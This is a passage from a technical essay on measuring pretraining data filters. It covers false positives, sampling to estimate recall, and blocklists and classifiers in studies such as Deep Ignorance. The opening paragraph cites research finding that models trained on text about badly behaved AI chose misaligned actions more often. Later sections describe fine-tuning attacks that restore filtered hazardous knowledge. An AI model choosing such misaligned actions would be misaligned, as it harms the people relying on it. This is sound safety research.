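A developer could accept all of this and still prefer a broad filter, on the grounds that web text is plentiful and losing a few percent of it will hardly affect a model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage blocklist to remove text about AI, to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. That much general web text is unlikely to be about AI, so the list probably caught a lot of unrelated material.

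They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the text that the blocklist had kept, so the model still trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. The filter was crude, but it seems to have worked. In test scenarios based on articles about AI safety, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

Tice and colleagues report that their approach lowered average performance across seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. Their recommended approach adds text about well-behaved AI systems, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the blocklist. The Filtered model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is better evidence. Filtering removed 5.5% of its training tokens, most of them probably harmless, and its general capabilities stayed broadly similar to those of the unfiltered model at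 both sizes.

False positives can do this little harm because the same facts often appear on many web pages. Suppose a fact appears on $k$ pages and the filter wrongly removes each page independently with probability $q$. The chance that it removes all of them is $q^k$. If $q$ is 5%, that chance is 1 in 8,000 for a fact on three pages and negligible for a fact on ten.

The argument assumes that errors are independent, but errors with a shared cause are not. If a filter removes 90% of safety data sheets, a fact that appears on only three of them and nowhere else has a 73% chance of disappearing from the corpus. Drawing more text from the kept corpus, as Tice and colleagues did, cannot restore that fact, because the replacement text has already passed the same filter. The extra text only gives more weight to subjects that the filter doesn't remove.

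False positives therefore do more harm when the removed knowledge is scarce, and especially when it is also close to the target property. For example, a chemical-weapons filter is prone to remove harmless toxicology that a model needs to answer questions about a spill or a poisoning. Tice and colleagues faced a version of this problem and designed their blocklist to leave basic knowledge about AI in the corpus.

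General benchmarks will rarely reveal such a loss. If 1% of a benchmark's questions depend on the missing knowledge and the model's accuracy on them falls by 20 percentage points, its overall score falls by only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Benchmarks will also rarely reveal the loss of text by or about a small group of people. Developers can better judge these losses by counting how many documents of each kind remain after filtering. Removing half of the cooking pages probably does no harm if there were a million of them, but it might if a filter removes twenty of the only forty pages on treating a rare poisoning.

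## Checking the kept text for harmful documents

Harmful documents that the filter missed are much harder to find than wrongly removed text. If an auditor samples the kept corpus at random, almost every document will be harmless. The classifier's scores are also a poor guide, because it scored every missed document as acceptable.

*DEMUN* (2026), which describes a search for sheet music in scanned library pages, shows that measuring what a filter misses takes more effort than measuring its false positives. The first filter processed about 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which roughly 1,500 contained music. The flagged images alone were enough to estimate the false-positive rate at about 2.5%. The researchers note that finding out how much music the filter had missed would require labeling all 4 million images by hand.

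### What a clean sample shows

Developers can label a random sample of the kept corpus instead of reading all of it. If a share $q$ of the kept documents is harmful, the chance that $n$ random documents include no harmful ones is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

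A clean sample of 3,000 documents therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the harmful share. The kept corpus in the earlier worked example has 971,200 documents, so it could still contain up to about 970 harmful ones. The filter in that example caught 9,000 harmful documents, so the sample shows only that its recall is at least 9,000/9,970, or about 90%.

The table gives the lowest recall consistent with a clean sample. The middle column is for the worked example, and the last is for the version with a tenth as much harmful text, in which the filter caught 900 documents.

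| Random kept documents, none harmful | Lowest recall, 9,000 caught | Lowest recall, 900 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 75% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 90% |

The rarer harmful text is, the more labels it takes to show the same recall. If 0.1% of documents were harmful before filtering, finding none in a random sample of 3,000 kept documents doesn't rule out that the filter missed half of the harmful ones.

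The filter in the example left 1,000 harmful documents, so a random sample of 3,000 kept documents would contain about three on average, and most such samples would contain at least one. If the auditors find exactly three, the 95% interval for the number of harmful documents the filter missed runs from about 200 to 2,800, which corresponds to a recall between 76% and 98%.

These figures also assume perfect labels. If the labellers overlook half of the harmful documents they read, the true limit is twice as high. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents, a sample of 3,000 produces about 30 false alarms, ten times the number of real finds, so someone has to check every positive label carefully. In practice, the figure of 9,000 caught documents is also an estimate, because it comes from an audit of the removed text.

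### Sampling where missed text is likely

The weighted sampling that helps in building a test set also works here. Auditors can sample more heavily from documents that scored just on the keep side of the cutoff, and from documents on related subjects, such as microbiology or industrial chemistry, whatever their scores.

Suppose that the 1,000 missed documents are spread as follows, and that the auditors label 1,000 documents from each part.

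| Part of the kept corpus | Documents | Harmful | Expected finds | Documents each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the cutoff | 20,000 | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| Related subjects, safer scores | 50,000 | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| Everything else | 901,200 | 100 | 0.1 | 901 |

The estimated number of missed documents now has a standard error of about 350, compared with 570 for a simple random sample of 3,000. A simple random sample would need about 8,100 labels to match that standard error.

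Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last row. Nine times out of ten, the auditors find no harmful documents there and estimate that the filter missed about 900 overall. The tenth time, they find one, which adds 901 to the estimate. Even when they find none, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 2,700 harmful documents in that part, which is higher than the bound for the whole corpus from a clean random sample of 3,000. Developers who mostly label documents from suspicious places will count the kinds of misses they expected precisely but learn little about other kinds.

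### Using a second detector

Searching the rest of the corpus requires a detector whose weaknesses differ from the filter's, such as a keyword list or a larger model trained on other labels. Experts read the kept documents it flags, and any they confirm as harmful are ones the filter missed.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a case from quality filtering, where a miss is a good document that the filter threw away. The developers trained two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same labels from a large language model. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, and the developers concluded that the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text, a problem the classification scores had not revealed. But because both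 classifiers learned from the same labels, comparing them could not expose mistakes in those labels.

The same developers also took useful factual pages from the top five results of a search and checked whether their corpus contained them. Of these pages, 35% survived final selection, 24% had been collected but discarded, and 41% had never been collected. The pipeline had therefore discarded about two fifths of the useful pages it had collected. Developers of a harm filter could do the reverse by asking experts to list documents they know to be dangerous and searching the kept corpus for them. Such a list doesn't depend on any classifier, but it covers only the documents the experts think of.

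A second detector can also give a direct estimate of recall. If a keyword search of the unfiltered corpus finds 2,000 confirmed harmful documents and the filter removed 1,800 of them, the filter's estimated recall is 90%. This estimate is too high if the documents found by the search are easier for the filter to catch than the rest, as they usually are. In the earlier example with explicit and oblique documents, a search that finds 80% of the explicit ones and 20% of the oblique ones would give an estimated recall of 96%, when the true recall is 90%.

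Researchers can know recall exactly if they build the corpus themselves. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a synthetic collection of simple stories in which English text stands for what developers want to keep and Spanish text for what they want to remove. The researchers set the share of Spanish text that the simulated classifier misses. Such experiments can measure how much a given amount of missed text damages a model, but not how much text a real filter misses.

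### Recall in a two-stage pipeline

Running a good classifier on a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. The AliceAI developers calculated that their larger classifier would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours. They instead ran lighter filters first and used the larger classifier only on the documents that remained. This kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute.

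In a two-stage harm filter, the first stage usually flags suspicious documents using little compute, and the second stage selects which of them to remove. As with Anthropic's two-step filter, the pipeline's recall is the first stage's recall times the share of flagged harmful documents that the second stage removes. If these are 95% and 90%, the pipeline's recall is 85.5%, and improving only the second stage can't raise it above 95%.

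Developers have to measure the second stage's recall on the harmful documents that the first stage flagged. If they measure it on all harmful documents instead and get 90%, the pipeline's recall could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It is 90% if the second stage also misses every harmful document that the first stage misses, and 85% if the two stages never miss the same document.

The two stages also leave missed harmful documents in different parts of the kept text. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents has 10,000 harmful ones, and the first stage flags 80,000 documents. With the recalls above, 500 harmful documents are among the 920,000 that no classifier reviewed, a rate of 0.05%. Another 950 are among the documents that the second stage cleared. If it cleared 50,000, the rate there is 1.9%, so a small sample is enough to measure it. The unreviewed documents need a much larger sample, and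 developers are more likely to neglect them.

### The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents in this way and trained models on the results. Their target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", the kind of biology in the WMDP benchmark's questions. It is related to biological weapons but safe enough to publish.

The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build the blocklist, the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract candidate terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected on the target subjects. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that were not flagged, about 375 million, stayed in the corpus and were never scored by a classifier.

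The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each flagged document in chunks and removed it if any chunk scored above the cutoff. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist on two test sets.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
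|---|---|---|
| WMDP's papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.3% | 98.0% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 44.0% | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that the blocklist probably catches the vast majority of documents with the target property. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the web documents in the second test all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Llama classified 1,027 of these as having the target property, and counting them as automatic successes is exactly enough to raise recall from 98.0% to 98.2%. The evidence for high recall therefore comes entirely from WMDP's papers and their rewrites, and the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the filters on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would be hard.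 They give no precision or recall for ModernBERT.

Labelling a random sample of the passed documents may still have given a useful estimate of the blocklist's recall. Llama classified 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as having the target property. If those were typical, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million flagged pretraining documents had it. At 98% recall, the blocklist would then have missed about 80,000 others, or 0.02% of the documents it passed. A random sample of 75,000 passed documents, no more than Llama had already labelled, would contain about 16 of them, compared with about 87 at 90% recall. Even if Llama wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents in the sample, experts could tell these two cases apart by reading only about 800 documents.

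### How the filtered models did

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and instructions, a stage known as annealing. The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone in both stages and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but added ModernBERT for annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The two filters therefore differ only in the last 9% of the tokens. The researchers also tried the other two combinations.

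| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
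| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the biothreat questions. In the cloze version, the model never sees the four options together, and the researchers count the option it gives the highest probability as its answer. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that near-random scores show the filters' recall was high enough. The cloze results support this, since every filtered model was within two points of chance. On multiple choice, however, the filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. They may be using clues in the answer options, or they may have learned from text the filters missed or from ordinary biology. Neither score measures recall directly. The questions also come from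 the same collection of papers as the blocklist, so they may not cover the kinds of text the blocklist misses.

It's unclear whether the strong filter removed more hazardous knowledge than the weak one. It did better on cloze and worse on multiple choice, but both differences are small for tests with about 1,000 questions. ModernBERT cleared nearly half of the flagged annealing documents without a clear rise in biothreat scores, so most of what it cleared was probably harmless. The strong filter also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher general average comes mostly from LAMBADA. That score rose by eight to ten points when the researchers trained finished models on some extra multiple-choice questions, so the higher average is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

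In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the researchers write that these results moved them towards thinking that underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering. The benchmarks suggest that a crude, broad blocklist reduces general ability only a little, although losing a rare subject would barely change the scores. They provide much less evidence about how common underfiltering is, because nobody counted the documents the filter missed.

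### Whether the missing knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by further training. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of WMDP's biothreat papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that leaves the training data alone and scrambles the trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Models protected by circuit breaking returned to roughly the unfiltered model's score after a small amount of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid their protection, though it didn't have this effect on the filtered models.

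The slow recovery is indirect evidence about how much harmful text the filter missed. A model that had learned the material from missed documents would probably recover it quickly, as the circuit-broken models did, so the slow recovery suggests that the filtered models mostly never learned it. The researchers claim resistance to tampering rather than immunity. They point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many more, though they expect good training data to be harder to obtain than extra steps. Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

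Filtering was much easier to undo in another experiment. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the documents most related to medicine from an educational web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The difference is probably due in part to the measure, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, which won't help it much with specific questions. But medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP, so a filter is likely to leave more of it behind.

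### Kinds of text that filters miss

A blocklist can miss a document that describes something without using its technical name. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* cover part of this problem, because three quarters of the target documents from WMDP were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Even if every document the blocklist missed was a rewrite, it caught at least 97% of the rewrites, so changing the genre rarely hid a document from it. But a rewritten paper tends to keep its technical terms, so the result may not apply to plain or indirect wording. Some people may also plant text on purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 5.5% of the planted text that a crawler captures gets through ordinary quality filtering, compared with 7.2% of genuine comments.

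Filters trained on one language can be unreliable in others. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT only on English, and they suspect that this is why it wrongly removed some translation exercises, such as a set of English and French sentences that included one about drought monitoring. If scores are unreliable outside English, the filter could also pass harmful text in another language. This probably mattered little for their models, since their web corpus was in English. Developers with a multilingual corpus would need to measure recall separately for each language. An English blocklist can catch some virus and gene names in French text because they are spelled the same, but it will miss terms written in Chinese or Arabic script.

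Filters that score whole documents also miss short harmful passages in otherwise harmless documents. In the medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the document classifier labelled only 18% of documents as medical, but 37% were more than a tenth medical. The classifier therefore left at least 19% of documents unflagged even though more than a tenth of their text was medical. The share would be far smaller for weapons-related text, which is much rarer. ModernBERT reduces this problem by scoring documents in chunks, but it only scores documents that the blocklist has flagged. It never sees a document that contains only one listed term. Removing individual passages or tokens avoids judging the document as a whole.

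Knowledge can also be spread over many documents, none of them harmful alone. A filter with perfect recall would keep all of them, because recall is measured only on documents that someone would label harmful. Glarou and Jaggi argue that even refined filters only estimate which documents teach the unwanted subject, so a model can still learn some of it from the kept text. In their experiment, removing medical documents also made the models worse at biology questions, though less than at medical ones. This suggests that the two subjects overlap, so biology documents probably teach some medicine.

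O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, in which case removing those documents would be enough. Their cloze results fit this view for single facts, which most WMDP questions test. The results don't show whether a more capable model could work out a dangerous procedure from many ordinary facts that no filter would remove.

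## Measuring the trained model independently of the filter

Developers filter a corpus to change what a model knows or does, so they also have to test the trained model. Scoring the model's output with the classifier that filtered the training data is easy but circular. If the classifier misses a kind of harmful text, that text stays in the corpus, the model learns to write it, and the classifier misses it again in the output.

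The bias is easy to calculate for a model that learns its corpus perfectly. After training on the filtered corpus, such a model would write only documents that pass the filter, so the same classifier at the same cutoff would flag none of them, even if its recall were terrible. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 documents, filtering would reduce the flagged share of the model's output from 2.9% to 0%, while the truly harmful share would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Real models learn imperfectly, and people prompt them with text that the filter would have removed, so their scores don't reach zero, but those scores still overstate how much filtering reduced harmful output.

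Researchers have often used the same classifier to filter training data and to evaluate the trained model. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers about Perspective, a free toxicity classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and counted 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They put each paper in only one group, so the survey doesn't show how many did both, but two of the most informative filtering experiments used Perspective for both.

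### DeepMind's 2021 experiment

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cutoffs are strict, since content moderators usually use cutoffs between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers had their own classifier but filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic evaluation.

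They also tried two methods that don't change the training data. An output filter generates up to four continuations and returns the first one that their own classifier, based on the language model BERT, scores below 0.01. A steering method called PPLM shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes.

The automatic test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 unfinished web texts, as prompts. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and the result was the number of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the human test, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings.

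| Method | C4 documents kept | Flagged, toxic prompts | Flagged, other prompts | Perspective and humans | BERT and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 100% | 31% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
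| Steering | 100% | 76% | 25% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training filter at 0.05, output filter and steering | 22% | 8% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The average human toxicity rating also fell, and the methods ranked in roughly the same order by human rating as by Perspective score. So the filters made the models less toxic as well as improving their scores.

Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters agreed with the score less often as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives. This is partly a base-rate effect. As toxic output becomes rarer, false positives make up more of what an unchanged classifier flags.

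The correlations give only mixed support for shared blind spots. Under the strictest training filter, Perspective's correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.49 to 0.30, while the correlation for BERT, which that filter didn't use, barely changed. But when the output filter selected text by its BERT score, BERT's correlation stayed about the same and Perspective's fell. With all three methods together, both correlations were about as high as for the original model. With 300 samples per model, differences of around 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

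The human raters also followed an adapted version of Perspective's instructions. Their ratings can therefore show where the classifier departs from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but not whether that definition is good. The raters found the definition hard to apply to satire, neutral reports of crimes and quotations of toxic remarks.

### The cost to text about and by minorities

Many of the false positives mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept trying to lower this model's Perspective score would largely be teaching it not to mention gay people.

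The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The model's loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller unfiltered model's 41.9%. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as the developers would want, but also by 7% on the least toxic.

Loss increased more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had almost identical losses for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar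 dialect gap for other detoxification methods.

Perspective's scores showed a dialect gap that the human ratings did not. For the model trained with the strictest filter, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for White-aligned English, a difference smaller than the standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The two measures are not quite comparable, because Perspective's figure depends on the worst of many continuations and the human figure is an average. Still, the gap may come mostly from how Perspective scores the dialects rather than from the toxicity of the continuations.

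A small rise in loss does not prove that a group has escaped damage. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that rejected 99% of passages about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token passage by no more than 0.046, far less than the 0.17 that the strictest training filter added on clean documents. But someone reading the model's outputs would immediately notice how rarely they mentioned women.

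This experiment is five years old, and its model and classifiers are well out of date. There seems to be no full repetition with current classifiers, but *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) checks one part of it on a small scale. The researchers altered a trained model, Qwen2-7B, to make it safer, and compared a current safety classifier with human judgements. In English, the classifier flagged 84 responses as unsafe before the change and 7 after it, while the humans flagged 88 and 3. At least four of the classifier's last seven flags were therefore false positives, even though it agreed with the humans on 96% of responses. The counts are tiny and the study involved no data filter, but its results suggest that a newer classifier does not remove the base-rate problem.

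### Less toxic writing, worse recognition

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which the researchers filtered C4 with Perspective at five cutoffs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of the text each model generated. To measure how well each model could identify toxic text, they fine-tuned it on datasets of offensive and hateful text that other researchers had labelled, then calculated its AUROC. They also tested question answering. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

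| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic writing | Recognising toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The most heavily filtered model generated the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxic text. The model trained without the least toxic documents was the best at recognition on every dataset. At the strictest cutoff, most of the damage was on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where AUROC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on one round of the dataset. It fell by less than two points on two easier datasets. This loss matters to a developer who wants to build a content moderator from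 the model, and Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritising recognition and curbing toxic generation later. The fall in question-answering performance is harder to interpret because, as they acknowledge, the stricter filters also left less training text.

The circularity matters most when the table's measure of toxic writing is used to choose between filters. Longpre and colleagues also tried filtering with C4's original word list. It reduced recognition by the same amount as the Perspective filter at 0.5 (1.8%) but lowered toxic writing by only 25.6%, compared with 35.0%. The classifier may be the better filter, or it may look better because Perspective also scored the model's writing. On the Pile, a public corpus drawn from 22 sources, the word list did slightly better than Perspective at 0.5, so Perspective's advantage isn't consistent. Determining which filter is better would still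 require a different measure of toxic writing.

Testing for properties that a filter was not meant to change can also reveal unexpected effects. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering C4 for quality increased the trained model's toxic writing by 7–11%. One likely reason is that their quality classifier favoured text resembling books, which contain more profanity and sex than most web pages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports a quality classifier that removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had classified as harmful, which would raise the harmful share of the text by about a quarter. The classifier's preference for book-like text can't be the whole explanation for Longpre and colleagues' result, though, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%.

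### Whether toxic text makes correction easier

Developers usually train a pretrained model further or steer it before releasing it, and this may work better if the model was pretrained on some toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models at each step.

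They expected toxic text to help because a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the unit vector along which the model represents the concept. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction may lie close to that of something unrelated, and steering away from one then damages the other. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the real models, simple classifiers trained on internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point better on average when the corpus was 25% 4chan.

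The next table compares models whose training data contained no 4chan text with models whose training data contained 10%. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from Toxigen (text about 13 demographic groups) and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise means the correction has damaged the model.

| Correction | Toxigen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
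|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
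| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections it was less toxic, and steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. However, the same steering setting raised the 4chan model's loss more, so comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Overall, the 4chan data still helped, but by less than when both models were steered at the same strength.

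Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With 200 prompts, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The DeepMind results suggest the opposite. After steering, the model trained on all of C4 still produced a flagged continuation for 76% of toxic prompts, compared with 37% for the most heavily filtered model. The comparison probably favors the filtered model because Perspective filtered its training data, but this is hardly enough to explain the whole difference. C4 may contain too little toxic text to help, since Perspective scores only 0.6% of its documents at 0.5 or above. Or the older steering method may be too weak to use a better representation. Either way, Li and colleagues' result does not mean that developers should simply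 loosen their toxicity filters, because a looser filter would readmit text the classifier scored as borderline, which may be very different from 4chan text.

The argument also doesn't apply easily to weapons information. To avoid insulting people, a model needs some idea of what an insult is, but it can refuse questions about nerve agents without knowing how to make one.

### When a perfect classifier would still miss the goal

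Li and colleagues knew which documents came from 4chan, so classifier error had little effect on their corpora. A perfect filter for toxic text would still have given them a model that was less toxic at first, but more toxic after correction, than one trained on some 4chan text. Whether a document contains toxic text is a proxy for whether it makes the model behave badly, and that proxy can fail even when the labels are perfectly accurate.

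Filtering can therefore miss its purpose for two reasons. The classifier may score text wrongly for the property it is meant to detect, and a better classifier would reduce this error. Training on text that has the property may also fail to produce the intended behaviour in the model, which a better classifier would not fix.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the second gap for image-generation models. They trained versions of the same model on about 8 million images, varying the share that was unsafe, then generated 10,000 images with each version, nearly all from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

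| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, but most of the unsafe output remained even when no training images were labelled unsafe. Unsafe images that the filter missed could in principle explain this, so the researchers removed the 14.7% of the pool flagged by any of four safety classifiers. The unsafe share of the output fell only to 13.6%. They attribute the remainder mainly to the model's ability to combine things it learned separately. For example, a model trained on images of knives, people and red paint may be able to generate a stabbing without a picture of one in its training data. Blind spots shared by the filter and the output measurement would make the filtered models look safer than they are, so they can't explain a rate this high.

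Text models may differ, especially for precise facts that a model cannot assemble from parts. Even for those, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that developers concerned with dual-use information care about what the model does for its users, not what it knows. The paper still considers filtering safer, because current safeguards added after pretraining are not robust.

Developers can tell the two gaps apart by having experts relabel samples of the corpus taken before and after filtering. If the harmful share has hardly fallen, the problem is in the classifier. If it has fallen a lot and the model behaves much as before, retraining the classifier would not help.

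### Designing an independent evaluation

People should rate some of the model's outputs without seeing the classifier's scores. The sample should include many outputs that the classifier scored as safe, because these will include the kinds of harmful output that the filter misses.

A second detector costs less than human raters, but it should be trained on different labels and preferably on a different kind of text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found a 77% overlap between what Perspective and another harm classifier removed, so two different classifiers may not be independent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, suggests a larger and slower model for offline work, since a classifier will miss the same content wherever developers run it. Friedrich and colleagues used four classifiers and required all of them to rank the training conditions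 in the same order, which is sensible when no single classifier is trustworthy.

The detector also has to stay the same throughout. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without telling users which version they were getting. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurements. Developers should save the model outputs so that they can rescore every model with a replacement detector.

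A model may have hazardous knowledge that it rarely mentions, so developers need to test for that knowledge directly as well as score ordinary outputs. The test questions should have played no part in building the filter, as WMDP's questions did in Anthropic's study. Developers should also try adversarial prompts. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, every model produced about 1% unsafe images from harmless prompts, whatever it had trained on, so a test using only those prompts would have found no effect of filtering. Developers should repeat the tests after later training, because even safe data can increase unsafe output. When the model trained without unsafe images was fine-tuned on a small set of safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

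Evaluators should also test harmless knowledge closely related to what the filter removes, such as toxicology and chemical safety for a weapons filter, or dialects, sex education and text about minorities for a toxicity filter. A control model trained with the same amount of text removed at random would show how much of any decline comes from having less text.

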